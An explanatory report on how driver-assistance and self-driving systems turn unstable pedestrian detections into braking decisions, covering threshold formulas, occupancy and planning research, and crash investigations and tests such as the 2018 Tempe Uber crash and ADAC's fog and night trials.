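Adding OccLinker to SurroundOcc made predictions for moving objects steadier but slightly less accurate. Adding it to ViewFormer, which already used earlier frames, improved all three measures and required another 0.01 s of computing time and 105 MB of memory. There are no separate results for pedestrians.

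The consistency score needs careful interpretation because real movement also lowers it. A pedestrian who walks 0.75 m between frames should leave some voxels and enter others, so even a perfect network would score below 100. A network that reacted too slowly could score higher than an accurate one.

Yu and colleagues demonstrate this with simple smoothing, which needs no training:

smoothed value = α × new value + (1 − α) × previous smoothed value

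Smoothing SurroundOcc's predictions with α = 0.45 raised consistency from 58.1 to 67.2 but reduced accuracy from 20.3% to 17.7%. With α = 0.15, consistency reached 89.2 and accuracy fell to 11.8%. Correcting for the car's own movement prevented most of the loss of accuracy. With this correction and α = 0.35, consistency was 61.7 and accuracy was 20.1%, which is slightly more consistent than OccLinker but less accurate.

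With α = 0.15, the same formula would almost remove a brief dip in a pedestrian's confidence score. If a steady score of 0.9 drops to 0.2 for one frame, the smoothed score falls only to 0.80. But if someone steps into view and immediately scores 0.9, the smoothed score passes 0.5 only in the fifth frame. After the person has left, it stays above 0.5 for another three frames.

Using more earlier frames did not keep improving OccLinker. In tests with SurroundOcc, accuracy was highest with one earlier frame and consistency was highest with two. With three, both were lower than with one. Older frames show the scene from farther back and may contain people who have since moved. OccLinker's image subtraction also becomes less reliable when the car moves a lot or the brightness changes suddenly, as at a tunnel exit.

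Newer occupancy networks use past data in other ways. LinkOcc (Yu et al., 2025) learns to link its internal representations of objects between neighbouring frames. In that paper's comparison, its consistency for moving objects was 60.3, close to that of SurroundOcc with OccLinker, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 16.8%. TQL-SSC (2026) uses earlier images to fill in regions that are hidden in the current one. LMPOcc-S (2026) uses predictions from earlier drives through the same place. Those predictions can help with a permanent wall or hedge, but they would not include a pedestrian who is behind it today.

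## How an uncertain detection becomes a decision to brake

The simplest rule is to brake when the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian ahead passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the score were a true probability and braking when no one is there were as bad as hitting someone.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the car will hit someone unless it brakes. If F is the cost of braking for nothing and M is the cost of hitting a person, braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Braking is therefore the better choice when

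p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is as bad as false braking, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 0.01, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, to about 0.001.

In this formula, p is the probability of a collision, which can be much lower than the existence probability. A tracker may give a 90% probability that a woman is standing at the kerb, but if there is only a 5% chance that she steps in front of the car, p is 0.045. The harm from false braking also depends on traffic. It is small on an empty road and much larger with a lorry close behind.

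### Why cars don't brake at 0.01

A threshold of 0.01 would cause a lot of false braking. Suppose a car meets ten objects an hour that each have a 2% chance of being a pedestrian it would otherwise hit. It would brake hard ten times an hour, and on average 49 of every 50 brakings would be unnecessary. By the formula this is still worthwhile, because 49 false brakings do less harm than one collision. But the driver would probably switch the system off, and then it couldn't prevent any collisions. The formula leaves this out because it considers each braking separately.

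False braking can also cause a rear-end crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, with the second one second (13.4 m) behind the first. The first car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver behind brakes just as hard after one second, the cars stop bumper to bumper. If that driver takes 1.5 s to react, the second car hits the first at about 22 mph.

The scores themselves are another obstacle. Calibration tests often leave out weak detections, so engineers know little about what a score of 0.01 means.

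Finally, the formula assumes that the car can't wait before deciding whether to brake. If a possible pedestrian is 40 m away, a car at 30 mph has about a second before the gap shrinks to 25.8 m, its stopping distance on a dry road. In that time the camera takes about 20 more images, which may show whether a pedestrian is there. The low threshold makes sense only when waiting longer could leave the car too little room to stop.

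### The highest threshold that misses nobody

Engineers can also choose a detection threshold by starting from the people a detector must not miss, as Feifel and colleagues proposed at a workshop in 2022. They trained 44 detectors, 11 from each of four network designs, and tested them on 348 clearly visible people in the foreground of CityPersons images. For each detector, they found the highest threshold that kept the number of missed people as low as possible. They treated this value as an upper bound because any higher threshold would miss more of these people.

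The bound varied greatly, even between detectors that shared a design and differed only in their random starting values. A manufacturer would therefore have to determine it again after each training run. Even at 0.01, the lowest threshold tested, seven of the 44 detectors each missed one of the 348 people.

A threshold this cautious lets through many false detections. Feifel and colleagues counted "ghost detections", boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. At the upper bound, the network design with the fewest still produced 0.48 per image. At 20 images per second, that would be almost ten per second, though many would lie outside the car's path and a single litter bin could cause a long series of them. The same design had the worst average miss rate on the usual benchmark, so benchmark rankings are a poor guide to how much false braking a safe threshold would cause.

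The bound is probably too optimistic for ordinary streets, because the team chose each threshold using the same images on which it counted the misses. Even without that problem, a detector that found all 348 people could still miss up to about 0.9% of such people elsewhere. More importantly, none of the 348 people is substantially hidden. A bound for pedestrians behind parked cars would have to be lower and would let through more false detections. Feifel and colleagues leave open how far tracking could relax the requirement that a detector find everyone in every image.

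### What a late decision costs

Waiting for another image stops being free once the car reaches its stopping distance. Suppose a car at 30 mph could just stop in time but starts to brake t seconds late. It reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × t)

where v is the original speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², a delay of 0.3 s costs 4.0 m and turns the stop into an impact at 27 km/h.

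| Delay | Distance lost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one frame at 20 frames per second) | 0.7 m | 11 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 1.3 m | 16 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 4.0 m | 27 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 35 km/h |
| 0.96 s | 12.9 m | 48 km/h |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so the first frame of delay adds the most speed. If a tracker spends 0.1 s waiting for three detections in a row, the car hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h. With a delay of 0.96 s, the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake.

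### When the score drops during braking

If one threshold controls both the start and the end of braking, a brief drop in confidence can release the brakes. Suppose the car in the example starts braking in time and slows from 48 to 36 km/h in half a second. The pedestrian's score then falls below the threshold for 0.3 s, and the car rolls without braking during that time. It hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h. If the brakes need another 0.2 s to rebuild pressure, the impact speed is 30 km/h.

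As in tracking, two separate thresholds can prevent this. The car might start to brake at a probability of 0.7 and release the brakes only when the probability falls below 0.2. The cost formula supports the lower release threshold. Once the car is braking hard, the driver behind has already had to react and the passengers have already been frightened, so continuing to brake does less further harm than starting did, while the harm of hitting someone is unchanged.

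How long the brakes stay on then depends on how the tracker treats missed detections. In the earlier example of a track with an existence probability of 0.95, the brakes would release after two missed frames, or 0.1 s, if the tracker assumed a detection rate of 90%. They would stay on for ten frames, or 0.5 s, if it assumed the 40% rate for a half-hidden person. Under a stricter rule, the car would keep braking until the camera had a clear view of the place where the person had been and found it empty.

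Holding the brakes for longer makes unnecessary braking worse. Half a second of hard braking for a shadow takes 13 km/h off the car's speed, but holding the brakes until the car stops leaves it standing in the middle of traffic. A system with strict conditions for releasing the brakes therefore needs good evidence before it starts braking, or must let the driver cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator.

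### Milder responses to weaker evidence

The car doesn't have to choose between full braking and nothing. For any response, the threshold is

cost of a false response / (cost of a false response + harm it prevents)

Suppose easing off the accelerator is a hundredth as bad as hard braking when nobody is there, and prevents a tenth as much harm when somebody is. With the earlier ratio of 100 to 1, the threshold for easing off is about 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for hard braking. The car can therefore ease off for a half-hidden pedestrian before it has enough evidence for an emergency stop.

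If the car loses 1 m/s during one second off the accelerator, it slows from 48 to 45 km/h. The lower speed and the shorter distance covered in that second let it stop 2.3 m earlier, a modest gain that makes up for almost 0.2 s of delay.

Pre-charging the brakes is even less disruptive. The system raises the brake pressure just enough to bring the pads close to the discs, so that full braking begins sooner if it is needed. Braking 0.1 s sooner shortens the stopping distance by 1.3 m at 30 mph. Passengers hardly notice pre-charging, so the car can do it even if many of the detections turn out to be false.

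In some places, a car has good reason to slow down even when it has detected no one. Suppose a person steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². If the car is travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h), it hits them at 42 km/h. It can stop in time only if it is travelling at 32 km/h or less. A better confidence score would not help, because the camera could not detect the person before they stepped out.

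### Driving past a hidden area

A car that always drove slowly enough to be safe whatever might emerge would crawl along any street with parked vehicles. Some planners instead limit the probability of a collision. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested such a limit in the CARLA simulator. A car approached an intersection where a parked truck hid pedestrians, who started crossing at random times and walked at 1 m/s.

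The team first simulated many approaches for each combination of position and speed. In these, the car held its speed and braked when a pedestrian came into view. The share of approaches without a collision over the next ten seconds gave the safety probability, which they stored in a table. The controller looks up the current value while driving. If the value falls below the required level, the controller chooses the acceleration closest to its normal one that satisfies

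rate of change of safety ≥ −0.2 × (current safety − required safety)

For example, if the required safety is 0.90 and the current value is 0.85, the safety probability has to rise by at least 0.01 per second. The car therefore slows down as it approaches the truck. But past a certain point, accelerating is safer because it gets the car out of the crossing sooner.

Wang and colleagues compared this controller with five others, using 50 runs per setting. The table gives the share of runs without a collision and the travel time. The required safety was 90% for the starts at 180 m and 60 m, and 95% for the start at 120 m.

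| Controller | Start at 180 m | Start at 120 m | Start at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes at any risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops first | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Plans for the worst case | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
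| Holds a set speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The probability-limit controller exceeded the required safety level in every setting and was faster than the other cautious controllers. The worst-case planner had collisions because its model of the car's movement was slightly wrong. TransFuser, a neural network that learned to drive by imitating an expert in CARLA, did badly in this scene, perhaps because its training included few similar ones. The last row reflects speed more than control, since the travel times imply averages of roughly 20, 46 and 14 km/h, and most of the collisions happened in the runs averaging 46 km/h.

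These results come from a very favourable setting. The controller's table used the exact distribution of times at which pedestrians would appear, and the car recognised every pedestrian as soon as they came into view, with no swings in confidence. On a real street, the system would have to estimate both how often people step out and how reliably it detects them.

The permitted risk was also far too high for real traffic. A limit of 5% or 10% per crossing might make a simulation informative, but a car can pass dozens of parked trucks on one city drive. Testing a realistic limit would take many more runs, because 50 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of 6%.

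### When the collision probability is wrong

A limit on collision probability is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested the effect of getting those probabilities wrong. In their simulation, a TurtleBot3, a small robot limited to 1 m/s, had to cross a corridor full of walking people. A car at 30 mph moves 13 times as fast, so the study's percentages don't apply to road traffic.

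The robot's planner runs 20 times a second, each time generating 400 possible movements for the next two seconds. It estimates the collision probability of each movement, rejects those above a limit, and averages the rest, giving more weight to the better ones. The paper gives the limit inconsistently, as 5% in one formula and 95% in another.

The team deliberately distorted two inputs, namely the uncertainty about the robot's own position and the uncertainty about where the people would walk. "Too small" in the table means that the stated uncertainty was smaller than the real error. Success means reaching the goal, and actual conflicts are the share of time during which the robot was within 0.8 m of a person. These are the results for the most crowded corridor:

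| Uncertainty about people | Uncertainty about robot | Success | Average speed | Predicted risk | Actual conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

Exaggerating the uncertainty about people made the robot slower but more successful. It took 63 s instead of 46 s to get through a less crowded corridor. In the extreme case, which engineers call "freezing", a robot finds no path that it classifies as safe and stops.

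Exaggerating both uncertainties might seem safer still, but success fell from 95.4% to 67.3% and the robot sped up. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to "probability dilution". Suppose the planner predicts that a person will be 1 m to the side of the robot's path, and a conflict occurs if the person comes within 0.4 m of its centre line. The chance of this depends on the standard deviation of the person's predicted position:

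| Standard deviation | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.1% |
| 1 m | 19% |
| 4 m | 8% |

Moderate uncertainty about a person's position raises the risk because they might step into the robot's path. With very large uncertainty, the person could be almost anywhere, so the chance that they are in any one place falls. Under a 10% risk limit, the robot would avoid the person when uncertainty is moderate but not when it is very large.

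The same could happen in a car. While a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, a tracker predicts their position with growing uncertainty. A planner that uses only the probability of a collision at a particular spot might then speed up because the pedestrian has been hidden longer.

The robot reached its goal more often with both uncertainties set too small than with the unmodified settings (87.7% against 78.0%), so the results don't support a simple rule that overconfidence is dangerous. All four versions predicted too little risk. Even the most cautious one predicted 1.59%, while conflicts took up 4.1% of the time.

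### Systems without a pedestrian score

In an end-to-end system, a network trained as a whole turns camera images into a planned path. The network may still detect pedestrians along the way, but the car follows the path, so engineers have no pedestrian threshold for braking to raise or lower. When a pedestrian is partly hidden, the instability can appear in the path instead. For example, one plan may call for the car to slow down for the person, and the next, half a second later, may call for it to continue without slowing.

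Many of these planners generate several candidate paths and choose the one with the highest score. If a path with braking scores 0.51 and one without it scores 0.49, a small change in the image can reverse the choice. *Not All Agents Matter* (2026) describes this kind of oscillation between strategies with similar risk and counters it by making each choice depend on earlier ones.

Researchers measure the instability by comparing where two successive plans put the car at the same moment. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for plans made 0.5 s apart. After correcting for the car's movement between plans, it compares the second point of the earlier plan with the first point of the later one, the third with the second, and so on. Suppose the first plan for a car at 30 mph is to brake at 7 m/s². The car follows it for half a second, and the next plan is to hold the remaining speed. The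 positions the two plans give for two seconds after the first plan was made are almost 8 m apart.

In Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, the average disagreement is much smaller. They tested four planners on nuScenes, including their own, called MomAD. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) later reported a result for another planner on the same measure. The table shows the disagreement in metres:

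| Planner | 3 s ahead, all scenes | 6 s ahead, all scenes | 3 s ahead, turns | 6 s ahead, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| VAD | 0.91 | – | – | – |
| SparseDrive | 0.85 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 2.90 |
| MomAD | 0.78 | 1.61 | 1.05 | 1.93 |
| ActWorld-JEPA | – | 1.60 | – | – |

An average of 0.8 m could come from small differences in every frame, or from a planner that keeps its plan nine times out of ten and changes it by 8 m the tenth time. The second would be far more dangerous when a pedestrian is behind a parked van, and the averages can't distinguish the two.

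MomAD reduces the disagreement by selecting the new candidate path closest to the previous one. It then combines that candidate with stored information about earlier plans to generate a new set of paths. On turns, this also reduced the collision rate at 3 s from SparseDrive's 0.98% to 0.79%, but across all scenes the rate rose slightly, from 0.18% to 0.22%. These rates come from comparing plans with recorded drives, in which nobody reacts to the planner. In CARLA, where the planner controls the car, MomAD completed 18.1% of the test routes successfully and SparseDrive 16.7%, so inconsistent plans were not the main problem.

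Following earlier plans can also do harm, because they may be wrong. If a child has just appeared from behind a van, the car should abandon its previous path at once. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reusing all past plans raised the average collision rate over six seconds from 0.92% to 1.01%. Its method reuses a plan only if it belongs to the same driving command, comes from a continuous sequence of frames and resembles a current candidate. With these filters, the rate fell to 0.76%. Storing four earlier states gave better results than storing six or eight.

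Other results suggest that better plans aren't necessarily steadier. NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, includes a score called extended comfort, which is higher when successive plans agree. On its hard scenes, MomADv2 had a higher overall score than TransFuser (39.5 against 23.1) but much lower extended comfort (51 to 53 against 76 to 79). In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), training on a larger set of alternative paths raised the planner's overall score on hard scenes from 50.8 to 56.1 but lowered its extended comfort on simulated continuations from 70.6 to 32.3. The training rewarded plans for being good individually, regardless of whether they agreed with each other.

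Several other remedies have less supporting evidence. *CodeWAM* (2026) uses the previous plan as a reference when it evaluates new ones. In one published sequence, its planned speeds stayed compatible over three updates, while two other planners' speeds exceeded the limit for consistency. That sequence shows predicted plans, not the movement of a car that followed them. *Echo Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to reconstruct the current scene from its planned path and penalises it for mismatches. This keeps the path consistent with the scene, but it doesn't directly compare one plan with the next.

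The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adjusts the network during the drive when fog, snow or a change in brightness makes the images unfamiliar. In one example with altered brightness, the planned paths became gradually smoother between the 7th and 15th frames. If those are the labelled nuScenes frames, which are half a second apart, the improvement took four seconds. Adjusting at that speed may help when a car drives into fog, but it is too slow for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

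None of these measurements separates pedestrians from other road users, or hidden people from visible ones. A planner that does not react to a half-hidden pedestrian in any frame can still get a perfect consistency score. As a safeguard, a separate system could check the planned path. Wang and colleagues' probability limit would allow this because the normal controller it corrects can be a neural network.

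## What road tests and crash investigations show

Road tests and crash investigations cover complete cars, with their own detectors, trackers and brakes, and most record only what the car did. If a car brakes too late, the pedestrian's confidence score may have dropped sharply, or the detector may have found the pedestrian in every frame and the planner may have predicted a harmless path for them. The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is unusual because investigators obtained the car's internal data.

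### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Nothing stood between the car and the woman, so the crash is evidence about unstable perception rather than occlusion.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. It lists each change in how the system categorised the woman and where it expected her to go. In that list, "other" means an unknown object.

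| Time before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
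| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane and path |

The first entry came from radar and the others from lidar. The system never categorised her as a pedestrian.

Each time the system changed the woman's category, it dropped her earlier positions from its path prediction. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the system usually treated her as stationary until it had seen her again in the same category. Then it gave her a goal typical of that category. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane, so the system predicted that she would pass beside the car when she was walking into its path.

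A steadier category might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 s before impact, the system had kept the same category long enough to make a prediction, but the prediction was still wrong. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could in principle predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept categorising them as pedestrians. Elsewhere the NTSB states more bluntly that the design did not consider jaywalkers.

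The system had enough room to stop when it first categorised her as a bicycle. It could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 m to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 s before the collision, so a correct prediction then would have let it stop with about 6 m to spare.

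At 1.2 s before impact, the car was about 22 m from the woman. The system detected an emergency, but Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed in a one-second delay before braking, called action suppression, so that the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. When the second ended, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so, as designed, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking as hard as it could. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

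Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little. Braking that builds up by 5 m/s² each second takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left, so the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. If the brakes had also reached 7 m/s² at once, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These figures are a best case because the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

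The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's inability to categorise the pedestrian and predict her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object's category changed.

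The timeline lists categories but not confidence scores, so readers can't tell from the published data whether the category switched because of tiny changes in two nearly equal scores or because of large swings. The data do show how an unstable output can do harm even when the sensors never stop detecting the person.

### Fog and rain in a weather hall

In April 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published tests of six cars in a hall in Roding, Bavaria, that can produce heavy rain, fog and a low artificial sun. According to Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie*, the cars drove at 30 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing at 5 km/h, and separately towards a stationary car with its tail lights on. The European safety programme Euro NCAP had announced that its ratings would account for bad weather from 2026, using manufacturers' own data. ADAC wanted to check whether such data could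 be trusted.

| Car | Sensors | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | camera, radar | 92% | stopped braking for the pedestrian in one case |
| Nio EL6 | camera, radar, lidar | 88% | little or no reaction in dense fog |
| Tesla Model Y | cameras | 78% | warned but did not brake in harder cases |
| Subaru Impreza | stereo camera | 77% | switched itself off in poor visibility |
| VW T-Roc | – | 65% | – |
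| BYD Seal | camera, radar | 38% | almost no reaction in heavy rain and dense fog |

The CLA's lapse most resembles the confidence swings covered in this report. The car detected the crossing dummy and started to brake, but soon stopped braking. Interia reports that this happened in light fog with rain, although the car coped with dense fog, and that on a real road the CLA would have hit the pedestrian. Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Assistenzsysteme im Regen und Nebel* describes the interruption as having no apparent cause.

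A collapse in confidence could explain why the car released its brakes, but so could a change in the planner's prediction. Once the car begins to slow, it will arrive later, and a dummy walking at 1.4 m/s might have left its path by then. But if the planner released the brakes for that reason, the car would arrive sooner than predicted, and the dummy might still be in its path. The test recorded the braking but not the car's internal data, so it can't show which explanation is right.

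The tests were also likely to miss rare lapses. Testers ran each scenario up to three times but stopped once two results matched. If a car wrongly released its brakes in one run out of ten, the first two runs would both go well 81% of the time, and testing would end before the fault appeared. The other five cars may therefore have the same problem, even though only the CLA lapsed, and only once.

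The Model Y had no trouble with rain or light fog. In harder conditions it detected the obstacles or issued a warning, but did not make an emergency stop. Interia reports that it warned the driver in every scenario, so the system had some evidence of a hazard even when it didn't brake. It may have a lower threshold for warning than for braking, or it may have recognised the obstacle too late to do more. No confidence scores are available.

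When visibility fell below 20 m, the Nio reacted inadequately or not at all despite its lidar, which suggests that more sensors don't always help. Fog droplets reflect laser light, so some of each pulse returns before it reaches the pedestrian. The distance was not too short for braking, since a car travelling at 30 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 9.1 m. By the fog formula, a visibility of 20 m would leave a pedestrian 9.1 m away with about 25% of the contrast they have in clear air.

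ADAC preferred the Subaru's response to such conditions. It warned the driver that visibility was too poor and switched itself off in a controlled way. The BYD neither reacted nor gave a warning. Aktuálně.cz's *Může se řidič v mlze spolehnout na senzory?* quotes ADAC's spokesman, Fabian Faehrmann, as saying that cars should tell drivers when poor visibility may limit their systems. To do that, a car has to assess the quality of its images separately from the objects in them, because an empty detection list could mean either a clear, empty road or thick fog.

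Detection may often have varied between runs in dense fog. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* states that many cars did not reliably detect the pedestrian or the stationary car in all runs. The company supplied the dummies and has an interest in promoting such tests, but its description agrees with the press reports.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

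In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla after four crashes in which the company's Full Self-Driving system had been active in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A central question in the investigation is whether the car detects when its cameras can't see well. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise.

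In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It now covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. The agency is concerned about the software that should recognise when glare or dust has degraded the camera images and warn the driver. In the crashes it reviewed, this software gave no warning or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA also reports cases in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

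A falling confidence score could cause the system to lose a lead vehicle, as with the car whose score swung in time with its emergency lights. But a tracker can also lose a vehicle by matching detections to the wrong track, or the system may never have detected the vehicle at all. NHTSA's public description covers warnings, detections and crashes, but does not include the scores needed to distinguish between these explanations. Upgrading an investigation also does not establish that a defect exists.

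Nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles are weak evidence of how often such failures happen without figures for the distance driven in poor visibility and the number of near misses. Most of the incidents involved other vehicles rather than pedestrians, but the late warnings matter for pedestrians too. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react to a warning travels 20 m at 30 mph before braking, so a warning in the last second is too late to prevent a crash.

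### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo's cars use radar and lidar as well as cameras.

Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, braked hard, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. If that is accurate, the problem was that the car had nothing to detect until the last moment. The SUV had hidden the child completely, so there was no confidence score that could drop. The child was partly hidden only after starting to emerge, which may have lasted a few tenths of a second.

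Before any part of the child was visible, only a lower approach speed could have helped. With the same braking over the same distance, the speed from which the car could have stopped completely is

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

By Waymo's figures, the car would have avoided hitting the child if it had approached about 1 mph slower. This result doesn't depend on how hard the car braked, but it assumes that braking started at the same distance from the child. NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

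Waymo also claims, based on its model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m and slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, so the claimed advantage amounts to braking about 0.3 s earlier. A computer could plausibly do that, but Waymo's comparison uses the same approach speed for the human driver, and a driver who knew the school might have gone slower.

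The company has published speeds and a description of the detection, but no confidence scores, so its account doesn't rule out that the score wavered for two or three frames as the child emerged.

### Official tests with a child behind parked cars

Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have both tested cars with a child dummy that moves out from behind parked vehicles at about 5 km/h. IIHS ran this test by day with cars traveling at 12 and 25 mph, while Euro NCAP's test speeds go up to 60 km/h (37 mph). IIHS's night test, in which reflective strips caused trouble, uses an adult dummy in full view.

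A simple model shows how little time such a test allows. Suppose the child is 0.5 m deep from front to back and the car will hit them 1.9 m beyond the edge of the parked vehicle. At 5 km/h, the child takes 0.36 s to become fully visible and reaches the point of impact 1.55 s after first appearing. For a car that brakes at 7 m/s² without further delay, the figures are as follows:

| Speed | Distance when the child first appears | Latest time to start braking |
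|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.9 m | 0.95 s after the child appears |
| 50 km/h | 21.5 m | 0.56 s |
| 60 km/h | 25.8 m | 0.36 s |

At 60 km/h, the car has to start braking as soon as the child becomes fully visible. A tracker that needed half a second to confirm a pedestrian would fail at that speed and barely pass at 50 km/h. This kind of test is therefore a demanding check of how quickly a system recognises someone who is partly hidden.

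This test is weaker evidence about confidence swings. The dummy comes into view once and stays there, so the visible share of its body only increases. A car can therefore pass without having to keep tracking the dummy after detection confidence drops. Testing that would require a second obstacle, such as a post or another pedestrian, to hide the dummy again after the car starts braking.

Published ratings also combine many tests. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025) gives the car 93% for protecting vulnerable road users. That score also covers tests involving cyclists and motorcyclists, and the injuries caused by the front of the car, so it does not measure how often the car avoids hitting a hidden child.

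In October 2026, ADAC published a night test of the CLA, the Model Y and the BYD Seal again, along with a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. For each car and scenario, testers first found the highest speed at which the car could avoid a dummy in ordinary clothing. They then repeated the run with the dummy in reflective clothing.

All six cars avoided an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but nearly all detected an adult in standard reflective workwear far too late or not at all. They all recognised a child in dark clothing, but almost all failed when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag. The CLA was the only car to recognise a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. For the adult in workwear, it warned too late or braked only partly, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*.

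If the dark-clothed child ran out from behind the same parked car, as the method implies, the obstacle can't explain the failures, because all six cars coped with it until the clothing changed. ADAC suspects that the fault lies more in how the software categorises people than in the sensors. In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, Faehrmann names reflective strips close to the ground as the likely trigger, which would explain why the vest caused no problems. The IIHS tests had already found that strips on the limbs stopped two cars from braking.

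The test is strict because each car was driven at the highest speed at which it could still stop in time, so even a brief delay in recognising the child would cause a collision. Because each car had its own test speed, the results can't be used to rank the six cars. They show that a change in a child's clothing can prevent emergency braking, but they don't show whether the detector's confidence score fell, it put the child in a different category, or it missed the child entirely.

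ADAC still recommends reflective clothing because it makes pedestrians much easier for human drivers to see. Since July 2026, the EU has required every newly registered car to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians, but the rules don't require it to work for pedestrians in reflective clothing.

### Cameras alone or with other sensors

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and many other manufacturers add radar, lidar or both. The argument for using cameras alone is that people drive by sight and roads are built for human drivers. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to determine which sensor is right when their readings conflict.

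The best evidence for this position comes from tests of complete cars. In ADAC's weather hall, the Model Y scored twice as high as the BYD, which has a radar. In AAA's tests, the 2025 Model 3 warned of a pedestrian as early in the dark as by day. S&P Global's *Tesla Model Y becomes first vehicle to pass NHTSA's eight-point ADAS test* reports that later versions of the 2026 Model Y were the first cars to meet NHTSA's new benchmark for driver assistance, which includes emergency braking for pedestrians. Euro NCAP singled out the Model 3 and the Model Y for praise among the cars it tested in 2025.

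Tesla also did well in a Chinese comparison of 36 cars, which Electrek covered in *A Chinese real world self driving test* (2025). Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self driving tech tests* lists a Model 3 and a Model X as each passing five of six scenarios, while the next best cars passed three. However, some cars faced only four or five scenarios, and the number of passes doesn't show how any car dealt with a partly hidden pedestrian.

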